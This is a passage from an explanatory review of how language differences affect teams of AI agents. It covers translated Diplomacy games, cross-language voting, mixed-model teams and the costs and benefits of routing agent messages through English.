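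A power with few units scores well but cannot defend itself, so disarming requires trust. For a simplified version of the game, Mukobi and colleagues proved that everyone does better the earlier they all disarm. But if they disarm before the final winter, the others must be able to punish a player who rearms and attacks. Poor communication can therefore lower scores by leading powers to keep armies they don't need, and it can also make armies get in each other's way.

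### The teams and the baselines

All seven powers ran on gemma-4-31B. England, Italy, Russia and Turkey wrote in English, while Germany, France and Austria shared a second language, which was German, French or Arabic depending on the game. As a result, 12 of the 21 pairs of powers needed a translator. Each game lasted four years, with three phases per year and five rounds of messages per phase, or 60 rounds in all.

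The researchers tried five translation models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Aya Expanse 8B, Gemma 3 12B and EuroLLM 22B. They ran each combination of language and translator five times, for a total of 75 mixed-language games.

The study measured success in four ways. Mean welfare is the average number of points per power. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the powers' yearly points, which is lower when the points are unevenly spread. If all seven powers average 4 points a year, both measures are 4. If six powers average 4.5 and one averages 1, the mean is still 4 but the geometric mean is about 3.6. The other two measures concern coordination. One counts failed orders, such as a move into a space that an equally strong unit tries to enter at the same time, and the other counts conflicts, which are spaces that several units contest.

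For comparison, the researchers also ran games in which all seven powers used the same language, again with five runs per language. Nash welfare showed that the model could play competently in all four languages. If a mixed English and Arabic game goes worse than both an all-English and an all-Arabic one, weak Arabic is unlikely to be the cause. The May experiment by Mukherjee and colleagues could not rule this out, because its only comparison was an all-English team.

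In two further baselines, the agents sent either no messages or random ones, such as a greeting followed by a random number. Both led to lower Nash welfare than real negotiation. This matters because a mistranslation can only do harm in a game where the content of the messages affects the outcome.

An important difference from the Tower of Babel problem is that the agents in these games were not supposed to read each other's languages, so any loss would come from the translation. A team without a translator might lose more, but here it might well lose less, because the players ran on a larger and newer model than any of the translators and might have understood the original messages better than the translations.

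### Stable welfare, less stable coordination

Mean and Nash welfare stayed fairly stable across languages and translators, while failed orders and conflicts varied more. Coordination tended to be worse in the mixed games than in the single-language games for French and Arabic, but it was better for German. Mohammed and colleagues show the sizes of these effects only in a chart, and each bar represents just five games.

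Welfare could remain stable partly because a failed order often does no harm. When two armies block each other, both stay in place and both powers keep their centres. The agents also had reliable information besides the messages, because their instructions listed every unit, centre and score, along with the latest orders of all seven powers. A bad translation could mislead an agent about another power's plans, but it was unlikely to mislead the agent about where that power's armies were.

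The messages were also repetitive. In one exchange from autumn 1902, all seven powers promised to keep the peace, some of them twice. One garbled promise among so many probably changes little. In a working team, a handoff is often the recipient's only source of information. The planner in the warehouse example has nothing like the game's map to check the misread date against, so a translation error could do more damage there than in this game.

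The researchers suspect that German helped because translation into English made the messages more formal. They searched for formal and informal phrases and found 323 shifts towards formality, all in the German games. Games with more of these shifts had somewhat fewer failed orders and higher welfare, but neither link was statistically significant. Since the shifts occurred only with German, the correlation may also exist just because the German games went well for some other reason.

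In the researchers' example, the formality comes from the agent's German rather than from the translator. The agent wrote that a demilitarised zone, an area both sides promise to leave empty, "bleibt für mich heilig", which the translator correctly rendered as "remains sacred to me". The model may write more solemnly in German, which would be a case of shifted behaviour, but then the all-German games should have benefited as well. With only five of those games for comparison, chance is also a plausible explanation.

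### Why translation scores miss coordination errors

The researchers rated the translations with COMETQE, which estimates a translation's quality by comparing it with the original text. Scores for translations from English into Arabic ranged from 55.2 for Llama 2 to 80.2 for EuroLLM. The scores were only weakly correlated with failed orders and conflicts.

To find out why, the researchers searched the messages automatically for seven kinds of change. The table shows how often each occurred and how its frequency correlated with the translation scores and the game results. A correlation of 1 or −1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means none.

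| Change in translation | Times found | Translation score | Failed orders | Conflicts | Mean welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very different length | 31 | −0.83 | 0.07 | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| Added preface, such as "here is the translation" | 2,142 | −0.93 | 0.03 | 0.04 | −0.11 |
| Changed four-digit number, such as a year | 79 | −0.89 | 0.06 | 0.07 | −0.09 |
| Different number of question marks | 29 | −0.77 | −0.10 | −0.11 | −0.23 |
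| Changed abbreviation | 2,216 | −0.45 | 0.32 | 0.28 | −0.26 |
| "Disarmament" turned into "armament" | 46 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.34 | −0.04 |
| More formal tone | 323 | 0.09 | −0.27 | −0.25 | 0.27 |

Only three correlations with game results were statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Changed abbreviations correlated with failed orders, and the disarmament error correlated with both failed orders and conflicts.

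Translations with an added preface tended to score badly, but an agent can easily ignore a preface. A more serious error may barely affect a general quality score. One English message wished everyone a peaceful autumn and looked forward to joint efforts "toward welfare and disarmament", but the Arabic version used the word for arming instead. That word reverses the proposal, even though the sentence is still fluent and nearly all of it is right.

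The seven searches also miss some errors. In the autumn 1902 exchange, most powers promised to hold their positions, but in the German translation Russia promised to withdraw all its units ("alle Einheiten zurückziehen") and Turkey promised to deploy its own ("einsetzen"). Both had probably written "hold" in English. A neighbour could plan quite different moves depending on which verb it read.

*Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (Haznitrama and Oh, 2026) found a similar gap in dialogue from film and television subtitles. The study tested ten translation systems on 5,624 scenes in Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean. For each scene, a model wrote a checklist of yes-or-no questions about meaning, purpose and social tone, and a judge model answered them. Checklist results followed the usual translation scores less closely for better translators. Among Gemini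 3.1 Pro's translations ranked in the top quarter by one of these scores, 10% to 12% met at most 60% of their checklist. Among those in the bottom quarter, 62% to 70% met at least 90% of it.

Such scores therefore seem good at detecting broken translations but poor at ranking fluent ones. But the checklists also have weaknesses. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them and judged all the translations, including its own, and human annotators agreed with its verdicts only 75.4% of the time.

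Mohammed and colleagues also tested a simpler kind of misunderstanding, in which readers miscount the people in a translated text. Four of the models translated 360 short English texts, each about one person, into Arabic, Russian and Romanian, and native speakers counted the people mentioned. EuroLLM had the highest or joint highest translation score in every language, but readers of its translations counted correctly only 77% to 81% of the time, compared with 87% to 89% for Gemma 3. A translation that changed "her" to "his" halfway through, for instance, seemed to describe two people. Some of the apparent errors may reflect differences in usage, since Arabic can use a masculine job title for a woman.

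### From a garbled abbreviation to a failed order

The researchers did not trace any single error from a message to a failed order, so this example is invented. England has a fleet in London and France has one in Brest, and both can reach the English Channel, which the game abbreviates as ENG. England writes, "I'm moving to ENG this turn, please stay out." The translator takes ENG to mean England, so France reads in French that the fleet is moving to England and that France should stay out.

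France had no plans to enter England. It concludes that the Channel is free and sends its fleet there. The two fleets are equally strong, so neither enters the Channel, and the game records two failed orders and one conflict. When France sees England's order afterwards, it may believe that England lied. If France then keeps a fleet it would otherwise have disbanded, it loses a point every winter.

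An error like this can persist after the message is gone. After each phase, the model wrote a summary of under 150 words for each agent, and in later phases the agent saw only the summary. In one German game, France's first summary recorded an agreement to keep the English Channel demilitarised. The next two summaries changed the location to the Strait of Dover, which is not a space on the board. The change did no visible harm, since neither power had a fleet in the Channel by autumn 1902.

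The number of failed orders that arose this way is uncertain. A correlation of 0.32 means changed abbreviations account statistically for about 10% of the variation in failed orders. If the 75 games were independent, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.51, but they are not fully independent because groups of five games share a language and a translator.

The direction of causation is also unclear. Powers that quarrel over the map probably mention more map abbreviations, which gives the translator more chances to get one wrong. Some of the changes are harmless. In one French message, "DMZ" became "zone démilitarisée", a good translation that apparently counts as a changed abbreviation.

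Another reason to doubt that the disarmament error was a cause is that it occurred only 46 times in 75 games. If agents had believed the false messages and kept more armies, welfare should have fallen, but the error's correlation with mean welfare was only −0.04. The error may have been more common in a language whose games had more failed orders for other reasons.

A direct test would restart the game from a position saved just before the agents give their orders. Researchers could give the agents the faulty translation in some runs and a corrected one in others, then compare how often the orders fail.

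### How far the results apply

The powers that wrote in German, French or Arabic were always Germany, France and Austria, which lie next to each other in the middle of the map, so the language border always ran between the same neighbours. For example, England and France always needed a translator to discuss the Channel, while Russia and Turkey could always discuss the Black Sea without one. A different division might have produced more or fewer conflicts.

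The translators were fairly small, and the researchers deliberately gave them only the text and an instruction to translate it. With no information about the game, they could not know that ENG was a stretch of water. Haznitrama and Oh measured how much such background can help. On difficult scenes, seven language models met 36.4% of the checklist when told only to translate. Adding a description of the scene raised this to 40.3%, and adding guidance on the purpose of the message and on the two cultures raised it to 51.3%. A stronger translator with a list of the game's abbreviations would probably have made fewer of the errors that matter most here.

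Translated conversations do not necessarily get much worse as they get longer. Over six turns, Haznitrama and Oh found no general decline in quality from one turn to the next. Whole conversations scored 1 to 2 points lower than their individual turns with good translators and 2.5 to 4 points lower with weak ones. But a game of Diplomacy has far more than six turns, and its players have reasons to distrust each other.

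The software may also have mishandled messages. The researchers say each player read only its own language. But in a sample of what France saw in a German game, the messages from Germany and Austria are in English, although all three powers wrote in German. The messages from the four powers that wrote in English are in German. The software may have stored only the translated version of each message. If it did so throughout, some agents read translations of messages they could have read in the original, and the mixed games tested something slightly different from what the researchers intended.

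### Other experiments that mix languages

Few other experiments have put agents with different working languages into the same task. Cheng and colleagues did this with a Prisoner's Dilemma that had no translator. For each of three small models, they ran 22,400 games between players with different languages and 6,400 between players with the same language. They reported only wins and losses, so it is still unknown whether mixed pairs cooperate less than same-language pairs.

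*Translating the Translator* also puts translation between agents, but to test English as a shared working language.

*SEATauBench* (2026) mixes languages in what a single agent reads. The researchers translated some of the descriptions of the agent's software tools from English into Thai, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Chinese, adding one language at a time. GPT-5 mini and a large Qwen3 model did slightly worse once the first three descriptions were in Thai, but adding more languages caused no further drop of that size. So the number of languages may matter less than whether there is more than one, at least for an agent that reads fixed descriptions. Messages from other agents are harder to prepare for, because they change from turn to turn and may contain unchecked errors.

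## When a mix of languages helps

Mixing languages can also improve a team's results. A model that answers the same question three times in English may well make the same mistake three times. If it makes different mistakes in Spanish and Hindi, comparing the answers across languages can expose the error.

Researchers tried mixing languages well before the Tower of Babel problem had a name. *Cross-lingual Prompting* (2023) has a model reason about a question in several languages and then takes a vote on the answer. *Empowering Multi-step Reasoning across Languages via Tree-of-Thoughts* (2023) raised accuracy with a single prompt that tells a model to simulate mathematicians who each reason in their native language and compare their reasoning after every step.

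### What a vote across languages needs

Voting across languages helps if the agents don't make the same mistakes and each is competent enough in its own language. The team also needs a sound way to combine several answers into one.

Suppose three copies of a model vote on yes-or-no questions, and each is right 80% of the time in English. If the English copies always make the same mistakes, their vote is also right 80% of the time. Now let two of them work in other languages, where each is right with probability q, and suppose that all three make their mistakes independently. The vote is right with probability

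P = 0.8 × (2q − q²) + 0.2 × q²

The first term covers cases where the English copy and at least one other are right, and the second covers cases where the other two outvote a wrong English copy.

| Voters | Vote is right | At least one voter is right |
|---|---|---|
| Three in English, identical mistakes | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| One in English, two others at 80% | 89.6% | 99.2% |
| One in English, two others at 70% | 82.6% | 98.2% |
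| One in English, two others at 60% | 74.4% | 96.8% |

The mixed team beats the English one only if q is above two thirds. The last column shows the score of a perfect selector, which would pick the right answer whenever any voter has found it. Weak voters hardly lower that score, but they can easily make a vote pick the wrong answer.

In practice, copies of a model make mistakes that are neither identical nor fully independent. In *Test-Time Scaling for Small VLMs on Multilingual Visual MCQ* (2026), a small model answered each exam question eight times in one language. On the Chinese questions, where all eight answers agreed unusually often, voting lowered accuracy by 2.8 points. Answers seem to vary more when the languages differ. In *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026), a model's answers to the same question agreed less across languages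 than within one. Independent mistakes could explain this, but so could the model being weaker in some of the languages.

### What voting achieves in practice

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Could Thinking Multilingually Empower LLM Reasoning?*, compared real votes with a perfect selector. They gave three models difficult science questions from the GPQA benchmark, translated by humans into 16 languages besides English. The table compares four English runs with one run in each of four randomly chosen languages.

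| Model | Four answers | At least one is right | Vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | All in English | 65.9% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Random languages | 70.0% | 51.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | All in English | 66.4% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Random languages | 70.2% | 48.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | All in English | 74.3% | 62.9% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Random languages | 75.5% | 60.0% |

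Mixing languages would have raised scores by 1 to 4 points if a perfect selector had chosen among the answers, but it lowered them by 1 to 3 points when the answer was chosen by vote. Gao and colleagues explain that often only a few languages led to the right answer, so adding more languages mostly added wrong votes.

The perfect-selector figures also overstate the model's ability. GPQA questions have four options, so four random guesses would include the right one 68% of the time. Making answers more random can therefore raise the figure even if the model is no better at the questions. Guessing can't explain the whole gain, because the figure also rose from about 90% to nearly 100% on school mathematics problems, where a lucky guess is unlikely.

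Letting a model choose between the answers worked even less well than voting in most cases. When Qwen judged its own answers, it chose the English answer 42.3% of the time when that answer was right and 39.3% when it was wrong. For Thai, the figures were 7.4% and 6.2%. Qwen's choice apparently depended more on an answer's language than on whether it was correct. The same misweighting of contributions may have affected the May team.

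A better way to choose among answers can recover some of the benefit of mixing languages. In *Best-of-L* (Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues, 2026), six small models answered school mathematics problems in eight languages. A vote across the languages scored below a single English answer for five of the models and about the same for the sixth. The researchers then trained a separate model, a verifier, on about 88,000 solutions marked right or wrong. Picking the solution that the verifier rated highest beat the single English answer by 2.8 to 7.2 points. But mixing languages beat having the verifier choose among several English solutions only when there were few solutions to choose from.

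Voting across languages sometimes beats voting in one language. In *Cross-Lingual Consistency* (2025), Gemma2-9B scored 90.8% on a set of school mathematics problems with a vote of 11 answers, each in a different language, and 88.0% with a vote of ten English answers. The set has only 250 problems, so the difference is seven problems. Accuracy was highest with 24 votes and slightly lower with 110.

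The clearest gains are on factual questions. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) had a model translate each question into another language, answer it there and translate the answer back. A vote across 13 languages was right 72.3% of the time, compared with 61.2% for a vote across 13 runs in the question's own language. A perfect selector would have reached 86.3% with the 13 languages and 76.1% with the single language. This makes sense because models recall facts unevenly across languages.

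Much of that gain, though, came from avoiding languages the model is weak in. A single answer reached 70.6% accuracy when the model could choose which language to think in. Voting across languages raised accuracy from 53.3% to 72.1% on Japanese questions but only from 70.0% to 74.1% on English ones, so a team that already works in English has much less to gain.

Some tasks don't need a selector. A team that collects ideas, for example, can keep all of them, so it benefits from variety even if nobody can tell which idea is best. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked models each open-ended question 15 times and had them think in various languages but answer in English. When Qwen3-8B thought in English, 28.6% of its answers were distinct, compared with an average of 36.0% when it thought in another language. Answer quality fell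 by only about one point out of 100. Mixing the thinking languages increased the variety further.

### Checking each other's arithmetic

An early study suggests both why a second language might help a team and how a weak agent can harm it. In *The Impact of Language on Arithmetic Proficiency*, Chen, Takamura and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 almost 40,000 additions and subtractions with instructions in 20 languages. Accuracy ranged from 51.3% in Hindi to 62.4% in English. Thai was the best language for addition, at 67.6% against 64.2% in English, but trailed English by 12 points in subtraction, so the best language can depend on the operation.

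Chen and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 and PaLM-2 check each other's sums, but only in English, because PaLM-2 did not support more languages. PaLM-2 alone was right 81.5% of the time. When GPT-3.5 checked its answers, accuracy fell to 76.8%, so the weaker model made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. PaLM-2's checking raised GPT-3.5's accuracy to 73.3%, which was still lower than PaLM-2's accuracy alone. An agent that checks answers in a language it handles badly could also lower accuracy.

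### Mixing languages within one model's reasoning

A single model can also mix languages while it works through a problem. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) found that QwQ-32B-Preview mixed languages in 77.4% of its answers to mathematics problems in Chinese. Accuracy fell by 5.6 points when they blocked all English words, but blocking English helped on questions from the Chinese college entrance exam. They then trained a small classifier to predict when switching would help, and steering the model with it raised accuracy by 2.92 points.

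Blocking English also removed the technical terms and stock phrases, such as "wait, let me double check", that the model habitually uses when reasoning in Chinese. So part of the 5.6-point loss may come from disrupting this habit rather than from losing a second language.

In *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (April 2026), Lin and Jurgens examined about 80,000 answers to questions in seven languages, including Amharic, Hindi and Yoruba. The odds of a right answer were nearly twice as high when the reasoning was mainly in English as when it was mainly in the question's language. Answers that mixed languages were more often right when they used words with the right meaning and balanced the languages more evenly, and more often wrong when they switched very frequently.

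These are correlations, and frequent switching may be a symptom of difficulty. Li, Xin and colleagues noticed that their model sometimes changed language completely when it got stuck, and often still failed. Lin and Jurgens also trained models to translate ordinary sentences into English, which raised accuracy on reasoning questions by 2.26 points in four low-resource languages. They attribute part of this gain to better switching, but the models may also have understood the questions better.

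None of this transfers directly to a team of agents. A model that switches language in the middle of its reasoning still has the original question and all its earlier steps in its context, while another agent may have only the message it was sent.

### Mixed-model teams in ALEM

Mixing models in a team can help with one part of a task and hurt another. In June 2026, Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues tested this in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, using ALEM, a survival game in which three agents explore, make tools and fight. They scored ordinary achievements (base tasks) separately from coordination tasks, in which several agents have to act at the same moment or in quick succession.

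Six mixed teams were compared with the average score of the same models in teams of three copies of one model. Coordination fell in all six, by 3.3 points on average, a large drop given that the best same-model team scored only 17.5%. Scores on base tasks rose in five of the six teams, and by 1.1 points on average across all six.

The researchers suggest that agents based on different models may have to reconcile different ways of communicating and planning. But some of this pattern could appear even if the agents understood each other perfectly. A base achievement counts if any one agent manages it, while the hardest joint actions need all three. Suppose that three models succeed at a step 90%, 60% and 30% of the time, independently of each other:

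| Team | At least one agent succeeds | All three succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of the 90% model | 99.9% | 72.9% |
| Three copies of the 60% model | 93.6% | 21.6% |
| Three copies of the 30% model | 65.7% | 2.7% |
| Average of these teams | 86.4% | 32.4% |
| One of each model | 97.2% | 16.2% |

The mixed team does better than the average when only one member has to succeed, and worse when every member does. The same would happen in a mixed-language team if the model were much better in some languages than in others.

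ALEM's teams mixed models, not languages, so its results apply to the Tower of Babel problem only by analogy. Models differ in skill and planning habits, while copies of one model working in different languages share most of these but may have trouble reading each other's messages. The evidence is also thin, and Tessera and colleagues call it initial. Two of the six teams consisted of the same three models in different roles, and reassigning the roles alone moved the coordination score from 5.0% to 8.6%.

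Another of their tests may be more relevant. When they stopped a team of Gemini 3.1 Pro copies from sending messages, its coordination score fell from 17.5% to 5.3%, while its base score fell only from 13.8% to 11.6%. If a language barrier made messages useless, a team might similarly lose most of its coordination while its members worked almost as well as before.

### When each effect should dominate

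Mixing languages is most likely to help when agents work separately and someone combines their answers once at the end. The agents then don't have to read each other's messages, which avoids handoff errors. The answers should be easy to compare across languages, as numbers and names are. The gain should be largest for facts that are better documented in some languages than in others, and small for questions that a strong model already answers well in English. Adding a language that the model handles badly, such as Quechua, could easily cancel the gain.

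The losses should outweigh the gains when agents have to build on each other's messages. Suppose the language difference spoils 1% of handoffs and nobody notices. After four handoffs, about 4% of the results are wrong for this reason, roughly as much as voting gained on Diskind and colleagues' English questions. After 20 handoffs, 18% of the results are wrong.

Discussion can also remove the variety that makes a vote useful. When Diskind and colleagues had a model answer in one language and then continue in another within the same response, it kept its first answer in 99% of cases. Similarly, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *M3MAD-Bench*, found that mixing different models in a debate usually brought no improvement and that debaters tended to reinforce each other's errors. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), adding a weak model to a debate with a stronger one could make the answers worse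 than without discussion. But *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) lists group diversity among the main reasons debates on logic puzzles succeed. Das and Roy (2026), in *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?*, found only modest, inconsistent gains from diversity alone, but larger ones when the most competent agents had the most influence.

Many real teams do some work separately and some together. Agents might first search separately in Spanish and Hindi, since each language can turn up facts the other would miss. They might then write a report together, and information can be lost each time they pass on a finding. Mixing languages could therefore help the search but hurt the writing, and the final score might show no effect.

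## Making every agent use one working language

If mixed languages do the most harm when agents build on each other's messages, an obvious remedy is to have all the agents write in the same language, usually English. Designers can write only the agents' instructions in English and leave everything else in, say, Hindi. They can let the agents read Hindi documents but have them write to each other in English. Or they can use English as a pivot language, translating everything into it before the agents start work. Full translation carries the most risk, and evidence against it is not evidence against English instructions or messages.

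### The case for English

In the May experiment, the all-English team beat the mixed-language team by 7.5 points, which supports using a shared language. But the exam questions were in English, so the all-English team had nothing to translate.

Models also tend to work best in English. All the agents that Caciolai and colleagues tested were less accurate in other languages, so a team that settled on Hindi would be using a language in which every member performs worse. In languages other than English, the three agents they examined more closely also used a larger share of their tool calls to look things up and a smaller share to take actions that change something, such as sending an email. GPT-5.4 also made 21.6% more calls overall.

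*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram, 2026) measured such changes directly. (This is a different Mukherjee from the one behind the May experiment.) The researchers gave models the same tasks in up to 41 languages and compared the steps each model chose, such as searching, translating or calculating. With random sampling switched off, the steps that four larger models chose for two language versions of a task were only 71% to 73% as similar as the steps they chose in two runs in one language. This figure overstates the similarity, because the steps for two unrelated tasks are already more than half alike by chance. Correcting for chance reduces it to about a fifth of its value. The researchers recorded the tool calls without carrying them out, so the test covers plans rather than finished work. Still, if a planner and a checker share a language, their steps should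 be more predictable to each other and to the people who supervise them.

English is probably also the easiest working language to enforce. In the same study, the models wrote their reasoning almost entirely in the Latin alphabet even when the task was in Hindi or Tamil. Even when told to reason in the task's language, Gemma 3 27B used a non-Latin script in only 0.79% of the relevant runs, and Sarvam-M, a model specialised in Indian languages, in only 0.08%. A team told to share Hindi might therefore write its messages in Hindi but plan in English. Agents that switch languages also mostly switch to English, and a one-line instruction may not stop them.

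### How frameworks bring English in

Many teams use English without anyone having chosen it. CrewAI, a popular framework for building teams of agents, wraps each agent's role and task in built-in prompts. These are stored in an English file, as a user noted in the forum thread *Issue with Prompt Customization Example*. Developers can replace them by giving a team its own prompt file, and CrewAI's guide *Customizing Prompts* lists changing the language as one reason to do so. But the sample prompt file in the guide's Korean edition is in English.

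Replacing the prompts changes the instructions the agents read, but not necessarily the language they write in. The reverse problem appears in *Prompting language for agents and tasks*, a forum thread from March 2025, where a user wrote a task in French and got an answer in English. English prompts around a French task could plausibly cause this, but a single case is weak evidence.

Agent2Agent, the public standard for delegating work between agents, leaves the choice of working language open. Each agent publishes a card that describes it to others. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, the required fields include the agent's name, skills, and default input and output formats, and the optional ones include security schemes and an icon. The card has no standard field for human languages that another agent could check before delegating a Turkish task, though a developer can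 mention Turkish in the free-text description.

English instructions seem fairly harmless. In *The Role of Prompt Language and Translation-Theory-Driven Prompts in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 translated journalism between Spanish and Chinese, and its average quality score was 8.33 with English or Spanish instructions and 8.20 with Chinese ones. The choice of prompt language can matter more with older, smaller models. In *How and Where to Translate?* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo did worse when any part of the prompt was in the user's language (Hindi or French), but BLOOMZ models mostly did better.

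*SEATauBench* separates the parts of a tool-using agent's job that can be in English. Its customer-service agents worked in English and five Asian languages.

| What the agent works with | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Everything in English | 62% |
| Conversation in the user's language, the rest in English | 61% |
| Tool descriptions in another language, the rest in English | 55% |
| Everything in another language | 51% |

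The 55% comes from two models and the other figures from three, so the differences between rows are only approximate. But an agent that talked to customers in Thai or Vietnamese without a translator, while its rules, records and tools stayed in English, lost almost no performance on average.

### The English-routing experiment

In *Translating the Translator*, Agrawal, Feng and Leung tested what happens when messages between two agents have to pass through English. They used Aya-23-8B, a fairly small model built for 23 languages, in a compressed version that runs on a laptop. The task came from XQuAD, a set of passages and questions whose answers are phrases in the passages. Professional translators had produced versions of XQuAD in other languages from the English originals, and the researchers used 300 questions in each of four of those languages.

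The experiment compared three set-ups. In the first, one agent reads the passage and answers the question. In the second, an extractor reads the passage and writes down the relevant facts in the same language, and an answerer sees only those facts and the question. In the third, the model translates the same extracted facts into English. The answerer receives them with an English version of the question and answers in English, and a final step translates the answer back into the original language.

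| Language | One agent | Pair in source language | Pair through English | Only source-language pair right | Only English-routed pair right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 63.7% | 55.3% | 42.3% | 66 | 27 |
| Arabic | 54.7% | 43.0% | 26.3% | 67 | 17 |
| Chinese | 62.7% | 51.0% | 23.3% | 102 | 19 |
| Hindi | 57.0% | 44.3% | 13.7% | 106 | 14 |

English routing cost 13.0 points in Spanish, 16.7 in Arabic, 27.7 in Chinese and 30.6 in Hindi. The last two columns, which count questions, allow a check. For Spanish, the cost is

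(66 − 27) / 300 = 13.0%

The counts for Hindi give a gap of 30.7 points instead of 30.6 because the researchers subtracted rounded percentages. Chance is very unlikely to explain any of these gaps. Even the smallest, for Spanish, has a standard error of only about 3 points, so the true gap is probably between 7 and 19 points.

In one case, the passage named Kony Ealy, an American football player. The translation step turned his name into "Be Like Eli", and the answerer replied "Eli Manning", a different player. The researchers do not say which language this was, but it was probably Arabic, where "Kony" is spelled like a word for "be". The source-language pair got the question right. It only had to copy the name from the passage to the facts and then to the answer, which works even if neither agent knows who Ealy is.

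The single agent beat both pairs in every language, so using one agent was the best design for a task this short. Even when both agents used the source language, splitting the work lowered scores by 8.3 to 12.7 points, presumably because the extractor sometimes left out what the answerer needed.

### Why the cost may be smaller elsewhere

The scoring is harsh on translation because an answer counts only if its wording matches the answer key. "Sierra Highway" is wrong if the passage has "Sierra Freeway". The researchers also calculated a score that gives credit for partly matching words. On that measure, scores fell by 11.3 points in Spanish, 16.8 in Arabic, 18.1 in Chinese and 27.9 in Hindi. The exact-wording rule therefore explains a good part of the Chinese loss but little of the others, though the second measure also penalizes correct synonyms.

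The English route also adds two translations, and either one can spoil a correct answer. Suppose the model answers equally well in both languages, and each translation leaves a right answer intact with probability r. The English-routed pair's accuracy is then r² times the source-language pair's. To produce the observed results, r would have to be about 87% in Spanish and only 56% in Hindi. If r were 97%, translation would lower the Spanish pair's accuracy by about 3 points instead of 13. The quality of the translator therefore matters a great deal, and here it was the same small model that did everything else. A separate translator would not necessarily fix this. In *SoT* (2025), a study of multilingual reasoning, translation errors carried over into later steps whether the model or an outside translator had made them.

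The test favored English in one respect. The answerer got the question in English from the dataset, while a real system would have to translate it as well.

Agrawal and colleagues attribute much of the loss to the translation of the facts, but their evidence is weak. They measured how closely the English facts resembled the correct English answer, on a scale up to 100. The average was 83.9 when the pair succeeded and 57.0 when it failed. But however good the translation, the resemblance is low if the extractor picks the wrong facts or writes three sentences where the answer is one word. Marking the English answers against the English answer key before translating them back would be a better check. If most were right, the final translation would be the cause, and a team whose user reads English would not have the problem.

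The experiment tests a stricter design than the one many developers have, because frameworks don't usually translate every message twice by default. CrewAI, for example, puts English prompts around an agent's work without doing this.

The better-performing pair also shared a language, the one in which the passage was written. The result is a reason not to make a team work in English when the source, the question and the user are all in another language, but it is not an argument against having a common language. The experiment did not include a pair whose members worked in different languages and read each other's messages untranslated, so it cannot show how such a pair would have compared with the two it tested.

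### When translating into English helps

*No One Fits All* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used XQuAD with much stronger models, which allows a rough comparison. The models either answered in the original language or first translated the passage and question into English. The table shows how many points accuracy changed when they translated first.

| Language | Aya-23-8B (pair) | Llama 3.3 70B (alone) | DeepSeek-V3.1 (alone) |
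|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | −13.0 | −0.8 | +1.0 |
| Chinese | −27.7 | −2.2 | +0.6 |
| Hindi | −30.7 | −4.4 | −1.1 |

With DeepSeek-V3.1, translation made hardly any difference, but the test setup had changed along with the model's strength. The two larger models worked alone and did not have to translate their answers back. They could also still see the original passage while answering, so they could correct a mangled name, whereas the answerer in the pair saw only the translated facts. These figures therefore don't show how much of the improvement comes from the model and how much from keeping the original. Running the two-agent test with DeepSeek-V3.1 would help separate the two.

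Translation helped much more in languages the models handle badly. On translated MMLU questions, DeepSeek-V3.1 went from 72.0% to 80.0% in Sinhala and from 39.0% to 61.6% in Yoruba. A larger jump in Korean, from 36.1% to 84.8%, is probably a quirk of the prompt, since changing only the Korean instructions raised the score from 36.7% to 77.6% in a preliminary test by the same researchers. The questions were also first written in English, so translating them back partly restores their original wording. Material first written in Yoruba might gain less.

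*Translate-R1* (Jayarao, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) trained a small agent, Qwen3-4B, to decide when to call a translator. On question answering in low-resource languages, the agent scored 74.5% with the translator, compared with 54.0% after training without one. On mathematics, the figures were 61.2% and 28.0%. In high-resource languages, question answering improved by only about two points. The translator had 30 times as many parameters as the agent, so much of the gain came from using a more capable model. A team of identical copies has no stronger model to call unless its designer adds one.

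The training penalised a translation only when the agent could usually solve the same problem without it. The agent learned to translate most questions in low-resource languages and few in high-resource ones. It scored as well as an agent that translated nearly everything, at 66% of the cost. Asking a model whether it needs a translation works less well. Wu and colleagues found average accuracy of 82.8% with this method, compared with 84.0% when the model always translated.

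### The objection that translation cannot be a general solution

Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos argue that translation is a problematic fix that can never become an appropriate general solution, however good translation gets. They accept that a model may reason in English in many settings, but think that doing so would be "catastrophic" in many others. They argue that appropriate behaviour depends partly on language and culture, and that a system that treats all languages as versions of English can erase those differences.

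Translating everything into one working language can lose distinctions that a later agent needs. For example, Hindi has separate words for a father's younger brother (chacha) and a mother's brother (mama), but both are "uncle" in English. Suppose a family asks a team of agents who inherits a house. If the first agent writes "the uncle" in its notes, the next one may apply the wrong rule. A careful translator could write "the mother's brother", but only if it knows the distinction matters, and it may be translating before any agent has checked the law. Better translation therefore reduces this risk but does not remove it. In the English-routing experiment, the model also sometimes dropped local terms that had no direct English equivalent.

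Exam results give the objection little support so far. In Wu and colleagues' preliminary test, translation lowered accuracy on questions marked as culturally sensitive in only one of ten languages, Chinese, by 0.6 points. But MMLU began as an English-language exam, so it is a poor test of knowledge that exists mainly in other languages. Wu and colleagues also cite other studies in which models did better on culturally grounded tasks without translation.

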